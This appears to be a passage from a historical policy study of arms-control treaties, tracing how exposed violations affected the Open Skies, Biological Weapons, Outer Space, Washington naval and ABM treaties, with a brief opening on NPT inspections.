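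The United States had other reasons to leave. Its observation aircraft were nearly 60 years old and still used film, and in 2017 it completed only 64 per cent of its scheduled flights over Russia. Critics such as Senator Tom Cotton thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. Because of these costs, some officials wanted to leave whatever Russia did. But the costs did not force the decision, since Defense Secretary Mattis had supported the treaty in 2018 and the Pentagon had budgeted for two new aircraft. The timing suggests that domestic politics also played a part. By giving notice in May, the administration ensured that the country would be out whoever won the November election, and it ignored conditions that Congress had written into law for a withdrawal.

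The Orenburg refusal is the strongest evidence that exposing violations shortened the treaty's life. It was a new and fairly blatant breach, and by October 2019, a month later, the administration was threatening to leave. The refusal may have helped those who wanted to leave win the argument. The administration had already left the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal, however, and the longer record suggests that exposure mainly gave it grounds for a decision it was inclined to make.

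Exposure seems to have mattered more in keeping the United States out. Joe Biden condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration told allies that rejoining while Russia was still in violation could "send the wrong message", the Congressional Research Service reports. Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Air Force had taken the aircraft out of service.

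### Russia's exit

After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass what they saw to Washington. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov demanded written guarantees that members would share images only with one another and would not close the airspace over American bases on their territory. On 22 December 2020 Russia gave the other members until 1 January to accept a binding rule on the images. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking.

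On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would leave the treaty. According to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), Russia's foreign ministry blamed a lack of progress and accused the United States of using a "fictitious pretext" to upset the balance of interests among the members. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June (OSCE, *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty*, 2021), and its membership ended that December.

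Russia left because the American withdrawal had made the treaty a worse bargain for it, and perhaps because it no longer valued the flights enough to accept European assurances. No newly exposed violation prompted its exit. Exposure contributed only indirectly, by helping to justify the American withdrawal.

### What remains of the treaty

The treaty is still in force. It has 32 members, whose commission meets in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. At their fifth review conference, held there in October 2025, Belarusian diplomat Vasily Pavlov said that the two departures had cut the treaty's coverage area by 80 per cent, BelTA's *MFA* (2025) reports. Belarus has stayed in but has no observation aircraft, and Pavlov said NATO members had closed their skies to it and refused to discuss leasing it one. He added that some members might be thinking of leaving.

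It is unclear how often the remaining members still conduct observation flights, but they have few countries left to observe. Graef notes that NATO members agreed not to fly over one another. Of the 32 remaining members, 28 belong to NATO, and the others are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, and Ukraine.

The Open Skies Treaty never lapsed, but its members can no longer observe Russia, the country most of them joined to watch. Outlets including The Fulcrum describe the treaty's fate as a collapse, which is legally wrong but close to the truth in practice. A dataset that records only legal status would count the treaty as a survivor. Its lifespan is just under 19 years if measured to the American exit, or just under 20 if measured to Russia's.

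European governments may still want parts of the treaty back. In November 2026 their diplomats told the *Financial Times* that they were ready to talk with Russia about reviving older mechanisms for preventing conflict, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). The Belarusian news site Charter 97 reports that the Open Skies arrangements are among those under discussion.

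## Three treaties without inspection

No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, even though the Soviet Union secretly violated it on an enormous scale and Russia later admitted this. The United States cited far smaller violations when it left the Open Skies Treaty. Undetected cheating can't explain why the convention has lasted, because the Soviet violations became public.

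### Why the convention has no inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that peaceful or protective work cannot justify. They also give up equipment designed to spread such agents in war, and must destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in March 1975 and has no end date.

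Diplomats and analysts call the convention's central rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the Geneva meetings, explains that everything relevant to the convention is illegal unless a member holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that match that purpose. The rule therefore covers germs that nobody has yet discovered, but it is very hard to check. A laboratory may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and could use the same fermenter to grow it for a bomb. Under the INF Treaty, a banned missile was itself a violation, but an inspector who finds anthrax still has to work out what it is for. Counting stocks does not help much, because a laboratory can destroy a culture and regrow it from a single vial.

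The negotiators also had little interest in inspections. The Soviet Union had long opposed foreign inspectors on its soil. President Nixon had given up American germ weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. A 1969 British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this power out of the matching drafts they submitted in August 1971.

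A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto action. In 1987 the convention's members added an annual exchange of data on their laboratories and research. The State Department (2025) counts just over 110 submissions for 2024 from a membership of 186. The exchange is a political commitment outside the treaty text, and nobody has the right to check the submissions.

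### The Soviet programme

In 1973 and 1974, between signing the convention and ratifying it, the Soviet leadership greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and bred strains that resisted antibiotics. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made around 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

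Alibek said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a similar programme in secret. They were wrong, but the United States had no accepted way to prove it. This is some evidence for the usual view that verification helps honest parties show they are complying. The misunderstanding doesn't explain the whole programme, though, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want the weapons.

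On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Émigré and West German newspapers soon carried reports of an accident. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation and made its suspicions public. Moscow again blamed meat, and the conference still ended with a declaration that every member accepted.

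The Reagan administration went further, telling Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had an offensive germ weapons programme and had repeatedly violated the convention. Christopher Ford recounts this in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), written when he was the US assistant secretary of state responsible for such findings. The administration was right about the programme, but it also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for attacks in Southeast Asia. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and others argued that the samples were bee droppings. Because the administration had made a weak charge alongside a strong one, governments that preferred to doubt both could do so.

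Meselson had thought the meat story plausible. In 1992 and 1993 he and his colleagues interviewed families in Sverdlovsk and plotted where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Their results, published in 1994, settled the question 15 years after the accident. Inspectors with the right to visit hospitals and take samples could probably have settled it within weeks.

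### Yeltsin's admission

People who had worked inside the programme did most to expose it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network, including its work on plague. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in 1990 but did not make the matter public, apparently because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other agreements, including START.

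In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts blocked some questions and requests, but the visitors saw equipment, such as aerosol test chambers, that was hard to explain as vaccine research. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was on the team, later said the trip convinced him that the United States had no offensive programme. He left Biopreparat within weeks and moved to the United States in 1992, where he told officials what he knew. The visits had helped turn him into the most senior witness to the violation.

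Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the Soviet programme in early 1992 and banned such work by decree on 11 April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. His admissions left little doubt that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. In the INF dispute, by contrast, the United States never published its evidence and Russia never confessed.

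In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. Teams could go to any non-military biological site, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow. British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams made return visits, including to drug company plants. The three governments then argued about commercial secrets and about access to military laboratories, which Russia never opened. The process had gradually stopped by about 1996.

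The quarrel resembled the later ones over Open Skies flights, except that the visits were based on a political statement separate from the convention. That difference may have mattered, because the convention's text and membership were unaffected when the visits failed, whereas refusing an Open Skies flight breached the treaty itself.

### American findings since 1992

US governments have accused Russia of violating the convention under presidents of both parties, although their wording has changed a good deal.

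| US report | Assessment of the Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Maintains an offensive programme and has repeatedly violated the convention |
| 2005 | Continues to maintain an offensive programme in violation of the convention |
| 2010 | Does dual-use research, with no sign of a banned purpose; unclear whether it dealt with all the Soviet stocks |
| 2020 | Available information does not show that it destroyed or converted the Soviet programme |
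| 2021 | Maintains an offensive programme and is in violation |
| 2025 | Maintains an offensive programme and is in violation |

The 2005 wording that Ford quotes is just as explicit as the 2021 finding, which the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs article *Biological Weapons Convention* treats as the first explicit one of its kind. The 2005 report also named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and according to the Arms Control Association it listed more countries as breaking this convention than any other treaty. Russia denied the charge the next day, RFE/RL reported.

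In its 2025 report, the State Department concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. North Korea is the only other country it finds in violation. The department also has concerns about Chinese military research on marine toxins and about Iranian work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It dates China's old programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and lacks the information to say whether those weapons are gone.

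If the 2025 account is right, the country described so mildly in 2010 was cheating all along. It is difficult to know how much weight these findings deserve, partly because satellite images cannot show what a building is for. NTI's *Risky Business* describes images of large-scale construction at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military site near Moscow, that is consistent with a high-containment laboratory. The site's commander calls it part of Russia's biological defences. That could be true, since defensive research also needs such laboratories, but Russia's yearly declarations that it has "nothing new to declare" give some reason to doubt it.

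The American response has been mild. According to the Georgetown article, Washington raised no formal concerns under the convention after its 2021 finding. The State Department reports that it held no talks with Russia about the violation in 2024. It did impose sanctions that May on three Russian government bodies and four companies connected with Russia's chemical and biological weapons programmes.

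Russia has been keener to use the treaty's procedures. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories, obtained a formal consultative meeting of the members, and then took the complaint to the Security Council, which rejected its proposed investigation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's defence ministry argued that newly declassified American documents supported the charge. The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other pathogens. Such studies are legal if they serve public health, so the map alone is weak evidence for the charge.

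Without inspectors, governments can do little more than ask questions. After an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in autumn 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information, according to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). The death may well be unrelated to weapons, but the convention gives no outsider the right to inspect the institute.

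### The talks on verification

From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol to add inspections. It would have required countries to declare relevant sites and accept both routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, which was then a draft of about 200 pages. American negotiators said the measures would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. That December John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

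The Bush administration had a point about detection, because visits to declared sites would probably not have found a programme like Biopreparat's if it had stayed hidden among thousands of legitimate laboratories. But the rejection removed the only realistic chance to see whether the convention would have done better or worse with inspectors.

The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group missed that date. According to CBW Events, the members agree that their 2027 review conference should create another group to study compliance and verification. Even if it does, the next step would be more talks, so inspections are some years away at best.

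Members of the Biological Weapons Convention disagree about what the new group should discuss. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to concentrate on the bans and the duty to destroy stocks, while many other members wanted it to cover more of the convention, in some cases including its promises of technical cooperation. In August the United States also questioned a reference to legally binding measures. Yet in September 2025 President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

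By the end of the August session, the members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the group works by consensus, Russia and Iran had both raised objections in recent sessions, and no part of the text binds anyone until the members accept all of it. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026.

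### Why nobody left

The Soviet case includes the first three of the strong claim's five steps: violation, detection and disclosure. Some governments also responded, with accusations, private pressure, visits and sanctions. No response ended the treaty or led any member to leave it. Exposure is therefore not enough to end a treaty, at least when it comes from defectors and intelligence agencies.

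A defender of the claim could point out that the timing of Yeltsin's confession explains why other countries stayed in the treaty in 1992, since the Cold War was over and he had promised to stop. Timing explains less well why a very hostile American administration stayed after publishing its finding in 1984. It does not explain at all why the United States has stayed since 2021, while saying that the violation continues. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the ban a cornerstone of global peace and security in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention* (Rubio, 2025), and his department published its latest finding against Russia the following month.

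The most convincing explanation is that the United States would gain nothing by leaving. Withdrawal is legally easy, since the convention requires only three months' notice and has an exit clause much like the INF Treaty's. But the United States gave up germ weapons before the convention existed and has shown no wish to have them back. To defend against a Russian attack, it needs vaccines, drugs and detectors, all of which the convention allows. The INF Treaty, by contrast, kept the Pentagon from having missiles that some officials wanted for use against China.

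The Biological Weapons Convention has 188 members, according to Lawfare, so it would remain in force if the United States left. Its size doesn't explain why the United States has stayed, since Open Skies also had many members and the United States left it anyway. Large membership may still make leaving politically harder, because a country that quit a nearly universal ban on germ warfare would raise suspicion that it wanted the weapons.

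That suspicion depends on the strength of the norm, the widely shared belief that germ weapons are illegitimate. The norm is clearly real, since the Soviet Union hid its programme for two decades and Russia still denies having one. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for germ weapons spreading less widely than many people had feared. But the norm did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest such programme in history, so it seems to have done more to keep states in the treaty than to make them comply.

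A state that stays in the convention also keeps a platform for accusing others. Russia's complaints of 2022 would have carried less weight if it had been outside the convention. The diplomats most frustrated with the Geneva talks are not proposing to leave. CBW Events reports only murmurs among individual delegates about using a different forum. Richard Guthrie, who writes it, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons in war.

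None of this shows how inspections would have affected the convention. A formal finding from an international body might have forced governments to respond to violations they preferred to ignore. The chemical weapons ban, the nearest comparison, has inspectors and has also outlasted proven violations. A principal member of the convention ran a huge illegal programme for at least 17 of its 51 years in force, or for all 51 in the American view.

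### The Outer Space Treaty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids its members to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. Members may visit one another's bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but the treaty provides no inspections of satellites, which are the practical concern. Other countries can track a satellite with radar and telescopes, but these will not normally reveal whether it carries a warhead. Checking that would probably require examining the satellite before launch.

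In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon and said that deploying it would violate the treaty. Officials and press reports described a nuclear device, which could disable large numbers of satellites at once. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. In May an American official said that Russia had a satellite in an unusual high-radiation orbit and that Russia's claim to be testing electronics was not believable. The satellite was Cosmos-2553, launched in February 2022. In April 2025 commercial trackers reported that it appeared to be tumbling. Outsiders can learn a lot about a satellite's movements from such tracking, but little about its purpose.

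The United States and Japan asked the Security Council in April 2024 to reaffirm the ban and to call on countries not to develop such weapons. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said the text should have covered every kind of weapon in space. Its own draft the next month won seven of the nine votes it needed.

The treaty remains in force with more than 110 parties, and none has withdrawn, although a party can leave with a year's notice. This is much weaker evidence than the germ weapons case. The treaty bans putting a nuclear weapon in orbit but not developing one on the ground, so the violation the United States warned of in 2024 had not yet happened, and the first of the five steps was missing. The veto does show that a permanent member of the council can block action on a charge against it, a problem that inspections would not solve.

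### The Washington naval treaty

Treaties without inspectors do not always last. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building huge battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of their largest warships.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
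|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. The parties had to tell one another the dimensions and tonnage of new capital ships. The treaty gave nobody the right to board or measure a ship, so navies relied on their attachés, photographs and spies.

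Battleships are hard to hide, so countries cheated mostly on weight. Japan's Myoko-class cruisers were about a tenth over the limit, and Italy's Zara class exceeded it by more. The United States declared its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons by leaving out some 3,000 tons of added protection, and said another clause allowed this. Foreign experts found some figures implausible. When Japan declared only 8,500 tons for its heavily armed Mogami-class cruisers in the 1930s, British naval architects doubted that anyone could build such a ship at that weight.

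Britain got better evidence in August 1936, when the damaged Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard staff could see that the ship was well over 10,000 tons. This amounted to an accidental on-site inspection, but the British government apparently made no protest. An extra thousand tons on a cruiser did not change the balance between the fleets, and Britain had larger worries about Italy by then.

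Japan had already ended the treaty. Many of its naval officers had resented Japan's lower limit from the start, and their influence grew after a bitter domestic fight over another naval treaty in 1930. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. At talks in London in 1934, it demanded an equal limit for all the main naval powers, but Britain and the United States refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its text allowed.

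Exposed cheating played almost no part in Japan's exit. Japan objected to what the treaty allowed its rivals, not to violations by them. Britain and the United States, which had grounds to suspect Japan, wanted to keep naval limits. A 1931 book by the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley probably did more harm. It described how he had read Japan's secret telegrams during the 1922 negotiations, so the Americans knew the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. The book sold well in Japan and supported the view that the Americans had tricked the country into a bad bargain, though the navy's hardliners needed little persuading.

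Inspectors probably could not have saved the treaty. Accurate tonnage figures would not have persuaded Japan to accept a smaller fleet, and by autumn 1934 its designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Under the exit clause, notice from any one of the five powers ended the treaty for all of them.

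## The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge Soviet radar in Siberia that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union within months, but the treaty stayed in force for almost 19 years after the discovery. The first four of the strong claim's five steps occurred, as they did with the Soviet germ weapons, but this time the Soviet Union also undid the violation.

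### The limit on missile defences

The ABM Treaty (1972) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per area. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota, but Congress voted to close the site the day after it became fully operational in 1975.

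American officials supported the ABM Treaty because they believed that if neither country could block a retaliatory strike, neither would gain by attacking first. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a NIPP study by Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), reports that Soviet leaders had the more practical aim of avoiding a race in defences that would slow their production of offensive missiles.

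The treaty also banned preparations for a nationwide defence, and radars were the easiest part of such a defence for the other side to detect early. A country could make interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly. But it would also need large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to track incoming missiles and pass the data to the interceptors. Each radar took the Soviet Union about five to seven years to build and was too big to hide from satellites.

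An early-warning radar can also help direct a defence if it looks across the country's own interior. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". From there a radar can see missiles approaching but cannot follow them inland. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz describes the rule as a sort of insurance policy. If either country began building such a radar inland, the other would have years to respond.

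The ABM Treaty was one of the lightly verified agreements of 1972 and provided for no inspections. It set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise questions about compliance. Satellites were well suited to checking the treaty's radar rule, because photographs show where a radar stands and which way it faces. Photographs show a radar's purpose less clearly, and the treaty put no limit on radars that tracked objects in space. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve large radars of that kind, and then only for advance notice. The Soviet Union refused both requests.

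### The site near Krasnoyarsk

The CIA estimated from progress at similar sites that the radar had been under construction for two to two and a half years. Analysts had had little reason to search that part of Siberia. The taller of the radar's two main buildings eventually reached about 80 metres. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains instructions for American negotiators, gives the site's distance from the nearest Soviet border as more than 700 kilometres. The radar faced north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

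The United States raised the matter in the commission within a few months. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in his February 1985 report he dropped the "almost certainly". The first public finding came six months after detection, compared with about six years for the 9M729 missile. The radar case was easier to make because anyone with a satellite could check it. Reagan also had a reason to publicise it. In March 1983 he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop the kind of nationwide defence the treaty banned, and Podvig and Woolf point out that the accusation helped his administration answer SDI's opponents.

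Soviet officials replied that the radar would track spacecraft, and that nobody could judge its compliance before it began operating. The first argument was weak because the antenna pointed towards the horizon, and satellites at useful heights would seldom cross its field of view. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually had to concede that the radar was poorly suited to tracking spacecraft. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty.

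The Soviet government probably chose the site to save money. According to former officials, planners first considered Norilsk, in the far north, where the radar would have been legal. But building on permafrost, far from good road and rail links, would have been slow and expensive. Some Pentagon officials dismissed this explanation and thought the site ideal for directing interceptors. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for early warning and would close the last gap in Soviet coverage. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (The New York Times, 1986) reported the agency's view that the radar might be easy to attack, which would be a serious fault in a radar at the centre of a missile defence.

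Russian accounts also suggest that the planners expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical breach. If so, the prospect of detection failed to deter Moscow because it did not expect serious consequences.

### The visit and the Soviet offers

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took three Democratic congressmen, an American arms control scientist and some journalists to the Krasnoyarsk site. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that they took more than 1,000 photographs and nobody tried to stop them. The congressmen judged the radar unsuited both to tracking spacecraft and to directing a missile defence. They thought it was an early-warning radar, but too far from completion to count as a violation yet. The administration disagreed that it was too early to call it a violation, because the rule was meant to apply before such radars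 were finished. Shultz later said the visit had only confirmed what the United States already knew.

The visit undermined the Soviet cover story. A month later Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, announced a pause in construction, one of a series of offers.

| Date | Soviet offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | The United States stops work on its radars in Greenland and Britain |
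| October 1987 | Stop construction for a year | None |
| 1988 | Remove the equipment but keep the buildings | Both sides promise not to leave the treaty for an agreed period |
| August 1988 | Run the radar jointly to track objects in deep space | The United States accepts that the radar stays |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space research centre | None |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar | None |

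The Soviet Union based the condition in its first offer on a countercharge that the United States was violating the treaty by putting phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, both outside its own territory. The United States replied that it had operated early-warning radars at both places before 1972 and that the treaty allowed it to modernise them. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to drop the complaint if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation, but Shultz would not agree.

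The United States rejected every offer except the last. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Shultz's advisers Nitze and Timbie proposed two tests for a solution: it had to remove the early-warning capability and restore the years of warning that the negotiators had intended in 1972. A research centre inside the finished buildings would fail the second test, because the Soviet Union could turn it back into a radar fairly quickly.

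The treaty came closest to breaking down in August 1988, when the two governments met in Geneva for its five-yearly review. Pentagon officials wanted to declare a material breach, which could have let the United States end the treaty at once. The State Department opposed them. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) was a compromise. In it, Washington said that it would "have to consider" such a declaration and that the radar meanwhile made it impossible to conclude a START agreement. Reagan never declared a material breach.

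The private talks were more promising than that statement suggested. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review, the chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, conceded over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. He said a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and asked the Americans not to gloat if Moscow gave way.

Gorbachev gave way on the radar in a letter to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. That is hard to believe, since he had signed a memo on how to bargain over the radar in November 1987. The memo, in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations"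 of the ABM Treaty*, treated dismantling the radar's equipment as a last resort.

Demolition of the Krasnoyarsk radar started in about May 1990 and went slowly. In 1992 the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn what was left into a furniture factory, and by February 1993 the larger building was down from 19 storeys to five. The Soviet Union also corrected a smaller violation. It had moved parts of two missile-defence radars from a test range to Gomel, in what is now Belarus. It let American officials inspect them in 1987 and had destroyed them by early 1990.

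### Why exposure led to correction

The radar posed no urgent military threat. It was unfinished, and even a working radar could not have defended the Soviet Union without many more interceptors. Podvig and Woolf doubt that it mattered much militarily and note that the United States needed no particular countermeasure. Washington could therefore keep demanding its removal for years without falling behind militarily. The United States had less time in the INF dispute, because Russia was deploying the 9M729 by 2017.

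The Standing Consultative Commission contributed less than its purpose suggests. Koch and colleagues consider its discussions largely a formality with no visible effect on the outcome, because neither delegation could depart from its instructions. But Podvig and Woolf credit it with starting the discussion and keeping both sides focused on the same facts. That probably helped, though the breakthrough came in a letter between presidents.

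The effects of American pressure and the change of Soviet leadership are harder to separate. Gorbachev wanted START, better relations with the West and lower military spending, and the radar stood in the way. His predecessors had cared less about all three, and the same American complaints had not persuaded them. Yet Gorbachev took more than four years to agree to dismantle the radar, which suggests that he would have kept it if the United States had let him. The American refusal to sign START was effective because he wanted the treaty.

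He also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which was the main legal obstacle to SDI. While the radar stood, it gave Americans who disliked the treaty an argument for leaving. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed in 1989 that the Soviet admission had removed that argument, as Shevardnadze no doubt intended. Because the Soviet Union valued the treaty more than the radar, exposure gave it a reason to comply. Russia's attitude to the INF Treaty was nearly the opposite, since it had talked of leaving before anyone accused it of cheating.

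The American decision to stay is even stronger evidence against the claim that exposure destroys treaties. Reagan's administration had proof of a violation, a missile-defence programme that the treaty restricted, and senior officials who wanted a way out. It instructed its delegation to the 1988 review to reject any language suggesting that the treaty was working effectively. It stayed in the treaty anyway, perhaps partly because SDI was still years from producing anything to deploy. An unnamed expert cited in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the mid-1980s, predicted that the discovery would be the beginning of the end of the treaty's limits on the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union gave up the radar instead.

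### The price of the violation

Critics of the American response complain that Washington waited six years for an admission and penalised the violator very lightly. Koch and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this. The United States imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits in SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, and sped up a cruise missile programme, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general.

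Washington also softened its main threat. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. By February 1990 President George H. W. Bush had privately decided that reasonable progress on demolishing the radar would be enough for START. The two countries signed that treaty in July 1991, before the demolition was finished.

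Koch and colleagues nevertheless think the policy succeeded, mainly because the United States insisted year after year that the radar had to come down. They compare the case with Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea, and find that only the radar dispute ended in peaceful compliance. It helped that the treaty had only two parties. America's allies agreed that the radar was illegal but doubted that the violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues think the allies would not have held out for six years if they had been parties. Although a two-party treaty is legally easier to end after a breach, it may also be easier to enforce.

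The reply is more convincing than the complaint, at least for this radar. The delay did the United States little harm, because the radar never entered service. The Soviet Union lost what it had spent on the radar, and the gap in its early-warning coverage remained. The critics have a stronger case on deterrence. A government that expects six years of protests and no specific penalty may decide that a violation is worth trying, as Soviet planners apparently did. The policy also depended on luck, since Koch and colleagues accept that Moscow might have held out longer without Gorbachev.

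### The American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice that the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. He argued in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001) that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or hostile "rogue" states. The exit clause, like the INF Treaty's, required a statement of "extraordinary events". The formal notice went to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reports that the notice cited countries and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and said some had recently shown they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States.

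This argument concerned the treaty's limits and would have applied even if Russia had complied perfectly. By then Russia apparently was complying. In its last report on the subject, the State Department found no activity in 1998 by any former Soviet state that raised questions about compliance. Koch and colleagues write that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Someone using a dataset could easily conclude otherwise, because it would show a treaty with some verification, a proven violation and a later withdrawal by the country that exposed it.

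The September 11 attacks gave Bush a stronger public case. When the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, he said the attacks had made clear that the Cold War world for which the treaty was designed no longer existed (Bush 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). Russia's response was restrained. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could get through any missile defence (Putin 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*).

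## North Korea, Iran and Syria under inspected treaties

North Korea is the only country that has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it first gave notice ten months after inspectors began checking its nuclear declaration. No other case comes closer to inspections leading directly to withdrawal. The country that left was the one accused of violations, unlike in the INF and Open Skies disputes, where the accuser left. Inspectors also caught Iran and Syria violating multilateral treaties, but both countries stayed in.

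### How nuclear inspections work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in March 1970 and has about 190 members. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Each member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

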